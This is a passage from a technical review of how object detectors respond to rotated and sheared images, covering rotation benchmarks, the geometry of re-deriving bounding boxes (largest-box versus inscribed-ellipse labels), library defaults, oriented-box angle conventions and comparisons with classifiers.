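When a detector has trained on upright pictures, merging boxes works better than pooling features and improves the score as much as retraining the head on rotated pictures. One of the four copies is always within 45° of upright, so it resembles the training data. Pooling corrects the features, but the head still has to draw boxes around tilted objects, which it hasn't learned to do from upright pictures. Once the head has trained on rotated pictures, pooling gives the highest score, and merging boxes as well doesn't improve it.

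Pooling also raised the scores of the five other detectors in the study by 3.6 to 5.6 points. Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer to produce its boxes, scored 35.9 without pooling and 39.5 with it, while the others scored between 24 and 27 without it. Deformable DETR may be more accurate at every angle, so its higher score does not establish that transformers tolerate rotation better.

An older method straightens the features once instead of pooling many copies. *Rotational Rectification Network* (Weng, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gave a pedestrian detector a module that estimates how far the camera has rolled and turns the features back by that angle. The module improved detection under heavy rotation by up to 45%. The backbone test suggests this approach is limited, because straightened features can still differ from those of an upright picture.

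Shibata and colleagues show rotated pictures in which the ordinary detector reports skateboards and people that are not there, and others in which it misses fire hydrants. These few examples don't show how common each error is, and neither do the study's scores, which are all forms of average precision (AP) and so combine the two kinds of error.

### One object turned in a level scene

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) also counted the errors separately in *ContextShift*, but they rotated single objects. They cut one object out of a COCO picture, turned it by 45°, 90°, 180° or 270° and put it back in the same place. The program LaMa filled the hole with invented background. The test used 1,582 pictures in which the object took up less than a quarter of the frame and could turn without touching another labelled object or the edge.

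Their summary score, the relative area under the curve, averages the AP50 over the angles and divides it by the AP50 on the original pictures. With P(s) for the AP50 at angle s, it is

$$\text{rAUC} = \frac{1}{P_{\text{original}}\,(s_n - s_1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{P(s_i) + P(s_{i+1})}{2}\,(s_{i+1} - s_i).$$

A score of 1 means that rotation does not reduce performance on average. The angles are unevenly spaced, so their results have different weights in the average. If the formula uses degrees, the weights are 10% for 45°, 30% for 90°, 40% for 180° and 20% for 270°.

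The table covers only the rotated objects. The detectors ignored boxes with a confidence below 0.25, and the last three columns give the change from the original pictures:

| Detector | rAUC | Missed objects | False alarms | All boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | +147% | +6% | −24% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.53 | +62% | +1% | −41% |
| RF-DETR | 0.56 | +84% | +12% | −35% |
| YOLO26M | 0.61 | +87% | +2% | −29% |
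| D-FINE | 0.62 | +87% | +10% | −21% |
| Average | 0.57 | +93% | +6% | −30% |

Moving the object sideways or up and down instead gave an average score of 0.94, with 16% more missed objects and 20% fewer false alarms. (The study's summary table prints the 16% with a minus sign, but the figures for the individual detectors average to an increase.)

The percentage increases in missed objects depend on how many objects each detector missed initially. Going from 10 misses to 20 is a 100% increase, while going from 40 to 60 is only a 50% increase even though it adds more misses. Faster R-CNN's 147% increase therefore does not mean it is far worse than Deformable DETR, and their overall scores are close.

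At this confidence threshold, the most common effect of rotating an object is that the detector no longer reports it. The total number of boxes fell by 30%. If the detectors had still boxed the rotated objects but mislabeled them, the total would have stayed about the same and false alarms would have risen along with the misses.

Rotating an object worsens detection mostly for that object. When Zlotnikov and colleagues counted every object in the picture, the scores were between 0.92 and 0.94.

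Detection fell sharply at 45° and 90°, partly recovered at 180° and fell again at 270°. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that it recovered at 180° because an upside-down object keeps its coarse structure. The object's box also keeps its width and height, whereas a quarter turn swaps them. Abbas and Deny found the same pattern in classifiers, with the lowest accuracy at 90°. Borji's flipped pictures show that the recovery is only relative. The score of 0.57 probably makes rotation look somewhat less harmful than an equal average of the four angles would, because 180° has the largest weight in the score.

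### Do candidate boxes fail to form?

A detector can miss an object because it predicts no suitable box for it or because the box it predicts has too little confidence to pass the threshold. Zlotnikov and colleagues argue that the main cause is a lack of candidate boxes. They count an object as having a candidate if any predicted box overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5 and has a confidence of at least 0.01.

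Their own figures for rotation barely support this explanation. The share of objects with a candidate fell by only 1.6% on average, and by 3.6% for the worst combination of detector and angle. The confidence of the remaining candidates fell by 1.4%. Changes this small seem impossible to reconcile with a near doubling of missed objects.

Part of the explanation is probably which objects the table counts. In one experiment, which replaced the background with another photograph, the study describes counting candidates only for the manipulated object. It describes no such restriction for rotation, so the rotation figure probably includes all the objects that stayed upright. COCO's validation pictures contain 7.4 labelled objects on average. If only one of them is rotated and the others keep their candidates, a 1.6% fall overall corresponds to a fall of about 12% for the rotated object. This estimate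 is rough because the pictures suitable for rotation may contain more or fewer objects than average.

A fall of 12% is still far smaller than the 43% drop in the summary score. The results for all objects in the picture point the same way without relying on that estimate: the number of boxes above the 0.25 threshold fell by about 4.6%, roughly three times as much as the share of objects with a candidate. Many rotated objects therefore probably still have a well-placed box, but with a confidence between 0.01 and 0.25 or with the wrong label. (The definition of a candidate does not mention the label.)

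Zlotnikov and colleagues also lowered the confidence threshold almost to zero, which recovered only some of the missed objects, so some candidates do seem to disappear. The explanation has much better support for replaced backgrounds. In the scenes that suited the object least, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 22.5%, while confidence fell by only 3.3%. Both figures cover only the manipulated object. Under the study's own guide to interpreting the results, the explanation would fit rotation if candidates fell a lot and confidence fell a little, but both falls are small and nearly equal.

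Lowering the confidence threshold can recover objects whose boxes have low confidence, but not objects that have no box. It also produces more false alarms.

### Cut-out edges and invented backgrounds

The editing could also have caused the losses. A cut-out object has an unnatural edge, and the background LaMa generates may interfere with detection. The results for moved objects are the best check because moving an object requires the same cutting and filling, and exposes more of the generated background than rotation, which leaves most of the hole covered. Moving objects lowered the score by only 6%, compared with 43% for rotation. Enlarging them, which also requires cutting them out, raised it by 5%. The comparison is imperfect because each test used a different selection of pictures.

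Zlotnikov and colleagues tried five ways of blending a cut-out into its surroundings, from plain pasting to heavy smoothing, and the overall pattern stayed the same. They tested this only on replaced backgrounds, so the result is indirect evidence about rotation.

Retraining provides a stronger argument. They trained several versions of YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training pictures plus about 11,000 edited ones, with a different kind of editing for each version:

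| Edited pictures in training | rAUC on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| None | 0.594 |
| Shrunken objects | 0.619 |
| Replaced backgrounds | 0.635 |
| Moved objects | 0.655 |
| Rotated objects | 0.823 |

Training on moved objects closed only a small part of the gap, much less than training on rotated ones. The two should have helped about equally if edges and invented backgrounds were the main difficulty, so the detector mostly needed training on rotated objects. The training and the test used the same four angles, so angles in between were not tested.

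Training on rotated objects did not harm detection in unedited pictures. The detector's AP50 on 990 of them rose from 0.877 to 0.899, and it missed 18% fewer objects. But AP50 may be a poor measure of false alarms here. For every version of the detector, AP50 and the number of missed objects per picture add up to exactly 1, as they would if AP50 were just the share of target objects found.

The retrained detector also returned 29% more boxes. The original version must have returned at least 0.877 boxes per picture to find that share of the targets, so the retrained one returned at least 0.25 more per picture. It found only 0.022 more targets per picture, so fewer than one in ten of the extra boxes can account for the newly found targets. The rest could be correct boxes on other objects, duplicates or false alarms.

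### Recent tests, and the evidence on shear

Recent work on detectors rarely tests rotation of the whole picture. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) compares several versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, on distorted pictures. It leaves rotation out of the COCO tests on the grounds that such pictures are not typically rotated.

Training often leaves rotation out too. *CAppleNet* (2026), a study of apple detection, reports that the default training settings of Ultralytics, the library that supplies YOLO26M, include no rotation. Adding rotations of up to 15° slightly lowered YOLO26M's AP50, from 0.921 to 0.912. The test pictures came from a fixed camera, so they could reveal harm from the added rotations but not much of the benefit.

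Aerial photographs are the main exception, since they have no natural upright. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025) tested the RTMDet detector on them and found that it lost accuracy even under rotations by multiples of 90°, which discard no pixels. MessDet, a detector with rotation equivariance built into its architecture, was more stable. Evidently, training on images with no fixed upright does not guarantee that a detector will give the same results at every angle.

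Spieker and Gotlieb seem to have run the only direct test of shear on a general-purpose detector. They applied seven changes to 5,000 COCO pictures and ran an SSD detector with a ResNet-50 backbone on the results. The changes included rotations of up to 90° and shears of up to 45°, both in steps of 5°. A shear of 45° has a factor k of 1, more than three times the largest in *AutoAugment*. A picture failed the test if its AP dropped by more than 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1).

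Rotation caused the most failures of the seven image changes tested. Even small rotations caused many failures, and larger angles caused more. Four of the changes had failure rates above 70%. Shear must be one of them, because the three least harmful were blurring, left-right mirroring and conversion to greyscale. A learning program that chose one change and angle for each picture had failure rates close to those from an exhaustive test of every change at every angle.

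Spieker and Gotlieb did not count missed objects separately from badly placed boxes, so their results don't show whether detectors miss sheared objects entirely, as they often do with rotated ones. They also transformed the original boxes along with the pictures instead of drawing new ones from the objects' outlines, so some of the failures may come from the boxes used for scoring rather than from the detector.

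## Bounding boxes under rotation and shear

A program that rotates a labelled picture for training or testing must also supply new axis-aligned boxes. If it has each object's outline, it can rotate the outline and draw a tight box around the result. But many detection datasets contain only boxes, and an object's old box does not contain enough information to determine the new one.

### One box, many shapes

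The correct bounding box after a rotation depends on the object's shape as well as its original box. A box 100 pixels wide and 100 high could contain a square window, a round clock or a diamond-shaped road sign standing on its point. After a 45° rotation, the correct box is 141 pixels wide for the window, 100 for the clock and 71 for the sign, so the window's box has four times the area of the sign's. A thin stick lying along a diagonal also fits the original box. Its new box is 141 pixels long and very narrow, and is horizontal or vertical depending on which diagonal the stick followed.

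The usual solution is to rotate the box and draw an upright box around its four rotated corners. In *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021) call this the largest box method and list many code libraries and research papers that use it, including *Learning Data Augmentation Strategies for Object Detection*. The new box always contains the whole object, but it fits tightly only if the object reaches all four corners of the old box. Kalra and colleagues instead propose treating the object as the largest ellipse that fits inside the old box.

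### Deriving the two estimates

Put the centre of a box of width W and height H at the origin and rotate it counter-clockwise by an angle θ between 0° and 90°. A point (x, y) moves to the horizontal position x cos θ − y sin θ. Among the four corners, this is greatest at the lower right one, (W/2, −H/2), where it equals (W cos θ + H sin θ)/2. The opposite corner lies equally far to the left, so the full width is twice that. The same steps with the vertical position, x sin θ + y cos θ, give the height:

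$$\text{width} = W\cos\theta + H\sin\theta, \qquad \text{height} = W\sin\theta + H\cos\theta .$$

The points on the inscribed ellipse are x = (W/2) cos t and y = (H/2) sin t, where t runs from 0° to 360°. Their horizontal position after the rotation is

$$\frac{W\cos\theta}{2}\cos t \;-\; \frac{H\sin\theta}{2}\sin t .$$

An expression of the form a cos t + b sin t has a maximum of √(a² + b²), so the box around the rotated ellipse has

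$$\text{width} = \sqrt{W^2\cos^2\theta + H^2\sin^2\theta}, \qquad \text{height} = \sqrt{W^2\sin^2\theta + H^2\cos^2\theta} .$$

Both estimates use the same two lengths. The largest box method adds them, while the ellipse method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller unless one of the lengths is zero. At multiples of 90° one length is zero, so the estimates agree, and both are exact for any shape.

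For a 100 × 50 pixel box rotated by 30°, the largest box method gives a label of about 112 × 93 pixels, and the ellipse method gives one of about 90 × 66. If the object is an ellipse, the larger label has an IoU of 0.57 with the correct box, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.75.

If the two lengths are the legs of a right triangle, the hypotenuse is at least 71% of their sum. For an elliptical object, the larger label is therefore at most 1.41 times as wide and 1.41 times as high as the correct box, and its IoU with that box is at least 0.5. The IoU equals 0.5 only for a circle at 45°. Loose labels for roundish objects thus do little damage at the 0.5 threshold but a lot at stricter ones. In the 100 × 50 example, the IoU is 0.89 at 3° and drops below 0.75 at about 8.5°.

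### The same box under shear

A horizontal shear moves a point to x + ky and leaves its height alone. By the same reasoning, for positive k, the new widths are

$$W + kH \;\text{ for the box itself,} \qquad \sqrt{W^2 + k^2H^2} \;\text{ for the ellipse.}$$

With k = 0.3, the 100 × 50 box becomes 115 pixels wide by the first formula and 101 by the second. Both boxes are 50 pixels high, so their IoU is about 0.88, and the looser box still counts as a match at an IoU threshold of 0.75.

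For this shape and these strengths, rotation therefore makes the box label much less accurate than shear does. This is partly because a 30° rotation is a stronger change than a shear of 0.3, which tilts vertical lines by only 16.7°. But even a 16.7° rotation gives an IoU of only 0.64, because rotation loosens the box in both width and height, while a horizontal shear loosens it only in width.

Shear does more harm when an object is tall, because its top and bottom slide further. If the box is 50 wide and 100 high, the same shear gives widths of 80 and 58, and the IoU falls to 0.73. Rotation loosens a tall box and a wide box of the same proportions equally.

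### The argument for the ellipse

The largest box method guarantees that no part of the object sticks out of its label. Kalra and colleagues object that detectors are scored on IoU, and containing the object is a poor way to get a high one. A better label is the box b that has the highest IoU, on average, with the boxes that might be correct:

$$\hat{b} = \arg\max_{b}\; \sum_j p(b_j)\,\text{IoU}(b, b_j)$$

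Here the b_j are the possible correct boxes after rotation, and p(b_j) is the probability of each. These probabilities are unknown, so Kalra and colleagues estimated the average from random shapes that touch each side of the original box once.

Solving this separately for every box and angle would be slow, so they looked for one shape that would work well for all angles and proportions. They started from the full rectangle and adjusted it step by step to raise the average IoU, ending with something close to the inscribed ellipse. This is a numerical result rather than a proof, and it depends on which shapes are common. However, replacing the random shapes with the outlines of real COCO objects made almost no difference to the detectors.

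The ellipse is the best guess, but its average IoU with the correct boxes in this calculation was about 0.73, so a typical label would still fall below a threshold of 0.75.

### Ignoring small errors when the label is uncertain

Kalra and colleagues therefore also changed the training loss. Normally, the part of the loss that concerns the box pushes every prediction towards its label. Their version switches this part off when the prediction is already close enough to an uncertain label. "Close enough" means an IoU above the larger of 0.5 and

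$$C(\theta) = 1 - \frac{1 - \cos 4\theta}{2\,(1 - \cos 4\delta)},$$

where δ is an angle that the developer chooses. At 0° and 90°, where the label is exact, C is 1 and the loss always applies. C falls to 0.5 at the angle δ. With δ = 10°, a prediction for a picture rotated by 5° needs an IoU above 0.87 to escape correction, and from 10° to 80° an IoU above 0.5 is enough.

(One sentence in the study has the rule the other way round, with the loss applying only above the threshold. Upright pictures would then never train the boxes at all, so that must be a slip.)

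The detector thus learns to draw precise boxes from nearly upright pictures and applies this to larger angles, where it would otherwise reproduce the errors in the labels. Kalra and colleagues drew the training angles from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15°, so about half the pictures were rotated by more than 10° and therefore had the most lenient threshold.

### Results on COCO

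The main experiments used the RetinaNet detector. To test it, Kalra and colleagues rotated COCO's validation pictures by 0° to 40° and drew the correct boxes from the objects' outlines. They grouped the angles in steps of 10°, so each column below probably covers a range of angles.

| AP by training label | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest box | 35.2 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| Diamond inside the old box | 38.4 | 35.4 | 28.8 | 22.9 |
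| Random choice among possible boxes | 37.4 | 35.6 | 32.2 | 28.3 |
| Ellipse | 38.2 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 30.0 |
| Ellipse and new loss (δ = 10°) | 39.3 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 32.7 |

Between the first column and the last, the detector loses almost half its AP with the largest box but only about a sixth with the full method. Most of the gain at 30° comes from the ellipse (11.5 points), and the new loss adds nearly 3 more.

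Picking a possible box at random works much better than always picking the largest, probably because random errors partly cancel out over many training pictures, whereas the largest box is nearly always too big and teaches the detector to draw oversized boxes. The diamond tends to give boxes that are too small, and it works well at small angles but badly at 30°.

Kalra and colleagues chose δ using the same images they report results on, which slightly inflates the full method's scores. But δ values of 15° and 30° scored within 0.6 points of the chosen value at every angle, so choosing δ this way cannot explain much of the gain. The full method did about as well as training on boxes drawn from the objects' outlines when measured by AP50, but not when measured by AP75.

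### When augmentation does harm

Developers add rotated pictures to make a detector more robust, but the labels that come with them can make it worse even on upright pictures. Kalra and colleagues showed this on four smaller datasets. These lacked complete outlines, so the tests used only the original, upright pictures. With the largest box method, AP fell below that of a detector trained without rotation on all four. The loss was about a point on three of them and 11 points on photographs of transparent objects in bins:

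| Transparent objects, upright | AP | AP50 | AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation in training | 48.5 | 79.1 | 54.3 |
| Rotation with largest box | 37.5 | 79.1 | 28.5 |
| Rotation with ellipse and new loss | 50.4 | 81.8 | 56.8 |

AP50 did not change, so the detector still found and labelled the objects. AP75 fell by nearly half because the detector had learned to draw loose boxes around them, as the geometry predicts for roundish objects. With better labels, the same kind of augmentation raised all three scores.

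When rotation augmentation makes a detector worse, inaccurate labels may therefore be the cause. Kalra and colleagues report that fast.ai, a deep learning course, advises rotating images by no more than 3° for this reason. That limit keeps the labels accurate but excludes most of the angles a detector needs in training.

### When the test itself is wrong

In a test, loosened boxes cause correct predictions to be counted as errors. Suppose every object is an ellipse in a 100 × 50 box, and the test rotates the pictures by 30° and loosens the true boxes. A detector that draws a perfectly tight box around every object gets an IoU of 0.57 each time, so its AP50 is 100 and its AP75 is 0. Its AP averaged over the usual ten thresholds is 20, because it passes only at 0.50 and 0.55. A detector that had learned to draw the loose boxes would score 100 on all three measures.

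Under the horizontal shear of 0.3, the perfect detector would have an averaged AP of 80. This test would make rotation look much more harmful than shear even if the detector handled both perfectly.

Small rotations also cause this error. At 5°, the IoU in this example is 0.83 and the averaged AP of the perfect detector is 70. Spieker and Gotlieb, who transformed the original boxes along with the pictures, counted a drop of more than 5 points as a failure, so the boxes alone could have caused many of the failures at small angles. The error doesn't occur in Shibata and colleagues' COCO-Rot, whose boxes come from the objects' outlines, or in tests that use only multiples of 90°.

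### What current libraries do

The largest box method is still the usual default. For both rotation and shear, PyTorch's vision library moves the four corners of an axis-aligned box and takes their smallest and largest coordinates. In Albumentations, a popular augmentation library, *Rotate* and the affine transformation also use the largest box unless the developer selects the ellipse. *Rotate* draws angles between −90° and 90° by default.

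Ultralytics also starts from the corners, but if the dataset includes outlines, it replaces the result with a box drawn around the transformed outline. Rotation and shear are both off by default.

The DALI library from NVIDIA offers three modes for rotation. The default, "expand", encloses the whole rotated box; "fixed" keeps the original width and height; and "halfway" takes sizes midway between the two. The table applies these and the ellipse method to the 100 × 50 box at 30°, and gives the IoU with the correct box for three possible objects:

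| Label | Size | Object is an ellipse | Object fills the box | Object is a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest box ("expand") | 112 × 93 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| "Halfway" | 106 × 72 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| "Fixed" | 100 × 50 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Ellipse | 90 × 66 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

No rule is best for every shape. The ellipse method never does very badly here, but it is the wrong choice for a dataset of books or shipping containers seen from above, because these objects fill their boxes. NVIDIA rightly advises against "fixed" and "halfway" for elongated boxes at large angles. At 90°, the correct box is 50 × 100 for any object, and the "fixed" label has an IoU of only 0.33 with it.

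Applying several transformations in sequence can loosen boxes further. If a program rotates a picture by 15° and then back, the objects return to where they started, but the largest box method turns a 100 × 50 box into one of 125 × 100. PyTorch and Ultralytics can avoid this by combining a rotation and a shear into a single matrix, so that the box loosens only once, although the loosening still accumulates over separate calls.

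### Boxes that tilt with the object

An oriented box adds a fifth number, its angle, to the usual four. When the image turns by 20°, the box turns by 20° and keeps its width and height, so the label stays exact whatever the shape of the object. PyTorch handles oriented boxes this way.

They also fit a tilted, elongated object more closely than even the tightest axis-aligned box can. Liu, Pan and Lei (2017) point out in *Learning a Rotation Invariant Detector with Rotatable Bounding Box* that about 60% of the axis-aligned box around a ship lying at 45° can be background. Axis-aligned boxes also make neighbouring objects hard to separate. If two ships of 100 × 20 pixels lie side by side at 45° and only touch, their boxes still have an IoU of 0.53, so a filter that deletes near-duplicates above 0.5 would remove one of them.

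Liu and colleagues compared their oriented detector, DRBox, with two ordinary ones on satellite pictures. All three used the same convolutional backbone design. They rotated the test pictures in steps of 10° and measured how much AP varied, as a standard deviation in points:

| | Ships: AP | Ships: variation | Airplanes: AP | Airplanes: variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 82.3 | 5.5 | 99.1 | 0.3 |
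| SSD | 82.9 | 6.0 | 98.6 | 0.8 |
| DRBox | 94.1 | 0.9 | 99.3 | 0.5 |

Oriented boxes helped greatly with ships but hardly at all with airplanes, whose upright boxes change less as they turn because airplanes are about as wide as they are long. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the box format, because DRBox also starts from candidate boxes at several angles, 30° apart, so each candidate covers only a narrow range of angles.

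Oriented boxes are only approximate under shear, because shearing a rectangle generally produces a parallelogram, which PyTorch has to convert back into a rectangle. The true box depends on the object's shape. According to Albumentations' *bbox utils*, clipping an oriented box that extends past the edge of the image makes it axis-aligned and discards its angle.

### The jump in the angle

Describing a box by its width, height and angle can give nearly identical boxes very different numbers. *Learning Modulated Loss for Rotated Object Detection* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using OpenCV's convention, in which angles run from −90° to 0°. If a box with width 10, height 25 and angle −90° turns by one degree in one direction, it becomes (10, 25, −89°). A one-degree turn the other way would take the angle outside that range, so width and height swap and the box becomes (25,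 10, −1°).

These two boxes are only 2° apart. A loss that adds up the differences in width, height and angle gives 15 + 15 + 88 = 118, so training heavily penalizes a prediction that is almost right. Qian and colleagues also compute the loss with width and height swapped and the angle adjusted by 90°, which gives 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. They then use the smaller of the two losses. On DOTA, a collection of aerial photographs, this raised the average AP of a RetinaNet from 62.1 to 64.5. Describing the box by its four corners instead of an angle gave 65.6, and a similar correction for the order of the corners raised that to 66.8.

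Other conventions move the jump elsewhere. One common choice measures the angle of the longer side, which works until the box is nearly square. If a box changes from 50 × 49 pixels to 49 × 50, the other side becomes the longer one and the angle jumps by 90°. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretically Achieving Continuous Representation of Oriented Bounding Boxes*, checked 23 earlier approaches against six conditions and found that none met all six. The conditions include that a slight turn or change of proportions should change the numbers describing the box only slightly, and that a small error in those numbers should cause only a small error in the box.

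Their own version does, but it needs nine numbers. Four describe the upright box around the tilted one, and a fifth describes how far the tilted box's corners lie along the sides of the upright one. Four tilted boxes can share those five numbers, so the other four numbers are scores that select among them. With Faster R-CNN on DOTA, this version beat an earlier method called Gliding Vertex by 1.1 points of AP50 and 2.5 points of AP75.

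If the remaining errors are on nearly square objects, the gain should be larger at the stricter threshold, because even the worst angle error on a square, 45°, leaves an IoU of 0.71.

The problem persists in recent detectors. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Fourier Series Coder*, rotated one picture through a full circle in 1° steps and ran a detector on every version. The detector used an earlier method meant to remove the jump. It followed the angle of a rectangular object well but made sudden large errors on a nearly square one. Their method instead has the network predict the cosine and sine of 2θ and 4θ. The values for 2θ repeat every half turn, as a rectangle's appearance does, so −90° and 89° produce almost identical numbers. The values for 4θ repeat every quarter turn, as a square's appearance does.

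### What the box cannot fix

Oriented boxes change what the head has to predict, but they leave the filters in the backbone the same. If those filters produce features that no longer indicate a car when the car is upside down, the detector can't find the car with either kind of box. Half turns show this most clearly, because an axis-aligned box is still exact and the angle of an oriented box adds nothing. The four detectors in Borji's study still lost more than half of their AP on upside-down pictures.

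Qian and colleagues' results also suggest that an oriented detector still has to learn about rotation from its training pictures. Their network started from an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. After they corrected the jump in the loss, adding flipped, rotated and greyscale copies of the training pictures raised its DOTA score from 66.8 to 70.8. They did not test rotation separately, so its share of that gain is unknown.

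## Are detectors more sensitive than classifiers?

Published results seem to show that rotation harms detectors far more than classifiers, but the experiments differ in almost every respect, so they cannot settle the question. Random rotations of up to 30° lowered the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 67.9%, a relative loss of about 11%. Faster R-CNN scored an AP of 36.4 on upright pictures in Borji's test and 15.8 on Shibata and colleagues' rotated pictures, a relative loss of 57%.

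### Why the published figures are hard to compare

The classifier's pictures were rotated at most 30° from upright, whereas the detector's test covered the full circle. If the detector's angles were evenly spread, about five sixths of its pictures were rotated beyond the classifier's limit. Whether accuracy is measured under random or worst-case rotations matters just as much. Under the worst rotation, the same ResNet-50 scored 45.0%, which raises its loss from 11% to 41% over the same range of angles.

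Accuracy and AP also measure different errors. If rotation makes a detector's boxes less precise but leaves every label correct, the detector can lose AP, while a classifier whose labels also stay correct loses no accuracy. Loosened ground-truth boxes in the test can lower AP further, even when the detector's boxes are right.

The size of a loss depends on whether one measures it in points or as a share of the starting score. A ten-point loss is an eighth of the score for a classifier that starts at 80% accuracy, but a quarter for a detector that starts at an AP of 40.

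### Placing a box as well as naming the object

A detection counts as correct only if both the label and the box are right, so rotation can cause an error in two ways. Suppose rotation lowers both the share of correct labels and the share of well-placed boxes from 90% to 80%. If the two kinds of error occur independently, the share of correct detections falls from 81% to 64%, so the detector loses 21% of its correct answers. A classifier with the same labels loses 11%.

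Label and box errors are probably not independent, though. If rotation makes an object unrecognizable to the backbone, the detector may lose both the label and the box, so also requiring an accurate box would add few errors. Borji's results on upside-down pictures suggest that recognition is the larger problem, because the increase in missed objects lowered FCOS's AP50 far more than the increase in badly placed boxes did. But a half turn leaves the proportions of the correct box unchanged, so placement could matter more at other angles.

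Predicting labels and boxes may also require different features. Liao, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Rotation-Sensitive Regression for Oriented Scene Text Detection* (2018) that a text detector should identify text regions using features that don't change with the text's angle, but place a tilted box using features that do. Most detectors use the same features for both. Theirs applies each filter at eight orientations, producing eight response maps. It uses all eight to place the box, but only the strongest response at each position to decide whether text is present.

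The parts of this design were tested on street pictures with long, often tilted lines of text. The F-measure combines precision and recall into one score, which is high only when both are high.

| Features | Recall | Precision | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, shared by both tasks | 71.0% | 80.2% | 75.3% |
| Rotation-sensitive, shared by both tasks | 74.2% | 89.8% | 81.3% |
| Rotation-sensitive for boxes, rotation-invariant for labels | 81.5% | 85.4% | 83.4% |

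Separating the features accounts for about 2 of the 8 points gained. The other 6 came from giving both tasks more information about the angle.

Liao and colleagues also concede that the conflict may matter little for objects that are not long and thin, which fits the geometry. A 15° error in the angle of a 100 × 10 box reduces the IoU to 0.24, but the same error on a square reduces it only to 0.82. On a dataset of tilted English words, their full method raised the F-measure by only 0.9 points, and on horizontal text it made no difference.

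The experiment also doesn't answer the main question. All the versions were trained on tilted text, so their scores don't measure how much worse a detector trained on upright pictures would perform on rotated ones.

### Features that change when the picture turns

A classifier can combine features from the whole picture before it chooses a label, but a detector needs useful features at each object's position. *What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) tested such features on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The study kept DINOv2's features fixed and trained a single linear layer to convert them into classes. The score was mean IoU, which calculates the IoU between the predicted and true regions for each class, as it would for two boxes, then averages over the classes.

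They then transformed the test pictures, computed the features, reversed the transformation in the features and passed the result to the same linear layer. The shift moved pixels off one side of the picture and back in on the other.

| Mean IoU | Original | Shift | Top-to-bottom flip | 90° turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.456 |
| Retrained without position codes | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.482 | 0.436 |

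The features are therefore far from equivariant to rotation. The quarter turn reduced DINOv2's score by 40%, even though such a turn involves no interpolation or cropping.

The second row of the table shows that position codes are not the main cause of the loss, although a quarter turn moves patches to places where the network may be tuned to different content. Without position codes, the network treats the picture as an unordered collection of patches, so moving them cannot affect its predictions. A quarter turn also rotates the pixels inside each patch, and that must cause the entire loss in this version.

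This is a real problem for detectors, but classifiers may have it too. A classifier built on DINOv2 would receive the same altered features, and Pawlowsky and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy it would lose. A more complex head might also handle the altered features better than a single linear layer. Shibata and colleagues recovered a good part of the lost AP by retraining only the detector's head on rotated pictures.

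### Training recipes

Another possible reason has nothing to do with boxes. Some classifiers train on strongly rotated and sheared pictures, while a widely used family of detectors trains on almost none. The YOLO defaults leave both transformations off, although Ultralytics recommends rotation for uses such as drone pictures. Ultralytics' *YOLO26 Training Recipe* gives the settings that produced the released models in their final training on COCO:

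| Largest angle in training | Rotation | Shear |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoAugment*, for classifiers | 30° | 16.7° |
| YOLO26, smallest model | 1.1° | 1.5° |
| YOLO26, four larger models | under 0.01° | under 0.01° |

An evolutionary search chose the YOLO26 values by trying many variations of the settings. *Learning Data Augmentation Strategies for Object Detection* reports the opposite result from an earlier search, which used 5,000 COCO pictures and a RetinaNet detector. Rotation was the most common operation in the best combinations, even though it enlarged the boxes in the training labels. The YOLO26 values alone therefore don't show that rotation is bad for detectors, though looser boxes may be a drawback.

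The amount of data may explain the disagreement. Rotated copies add variety, which helps a detector trained on 5,000 pictures more than it helps YOLO26, which was trained on another large collection before COCO. If both searches ranked their settings by accuracy on ordinary pictures, as such searches usually do, neither selected for protection against rotation.

The contrast in the table also has exceptions, because some classifiers, such as the SWAG networks in Abbas and Deny's study, are trained without rotation too. Where the training recipes do differ, a detector may be more sensitive only because it was trained on fewer rotated images, and training both models the same way could remove the gap.

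### Does searching for objects help?

Detectors might instead be less sensitive, because they look for objects at many positions and sizes. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument about stop signs that other researchers had altered to mislead a classifier. The classifier had received tight crops of the signs, only 32 pixels wide. Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos, and both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

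They explain that detectors rarely get a box exactly right, so the sign's position and size within the box vary when the detector labels it. A misleading pattern has to work across all these variations. A tight crop removes them, along with the surroundings that might help to identify the sign. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

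Within two months, however, three of the same four researchers reported altered objects that fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). Tiny changes were enough to fool a detector on a single picture, but only large ones worked from different views. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) then produced stop signs that Faster R-CNN mistook for other objects at many distances and angles.

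Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, measured how often detectors missed altered signs in video. YOLO v2 missed them in about 85% of frames indoors and 64% to 73% outdoors. Faster R-CNN missed them in 86% of frames indoors and 40% outdoors, although the signs were designed for YOLO.

Both 2018 studies still describe detectors as harder to fool than classifiers, so a weaker version of the argument holds, but it is doubtful that it applies to rotation. Varying the position and size of the box can disrupt a carefully designed pattern, but a rotated picture contains no such pattern. Ordinary detectors also use upright candidate boxes, so they don't search across different angles.

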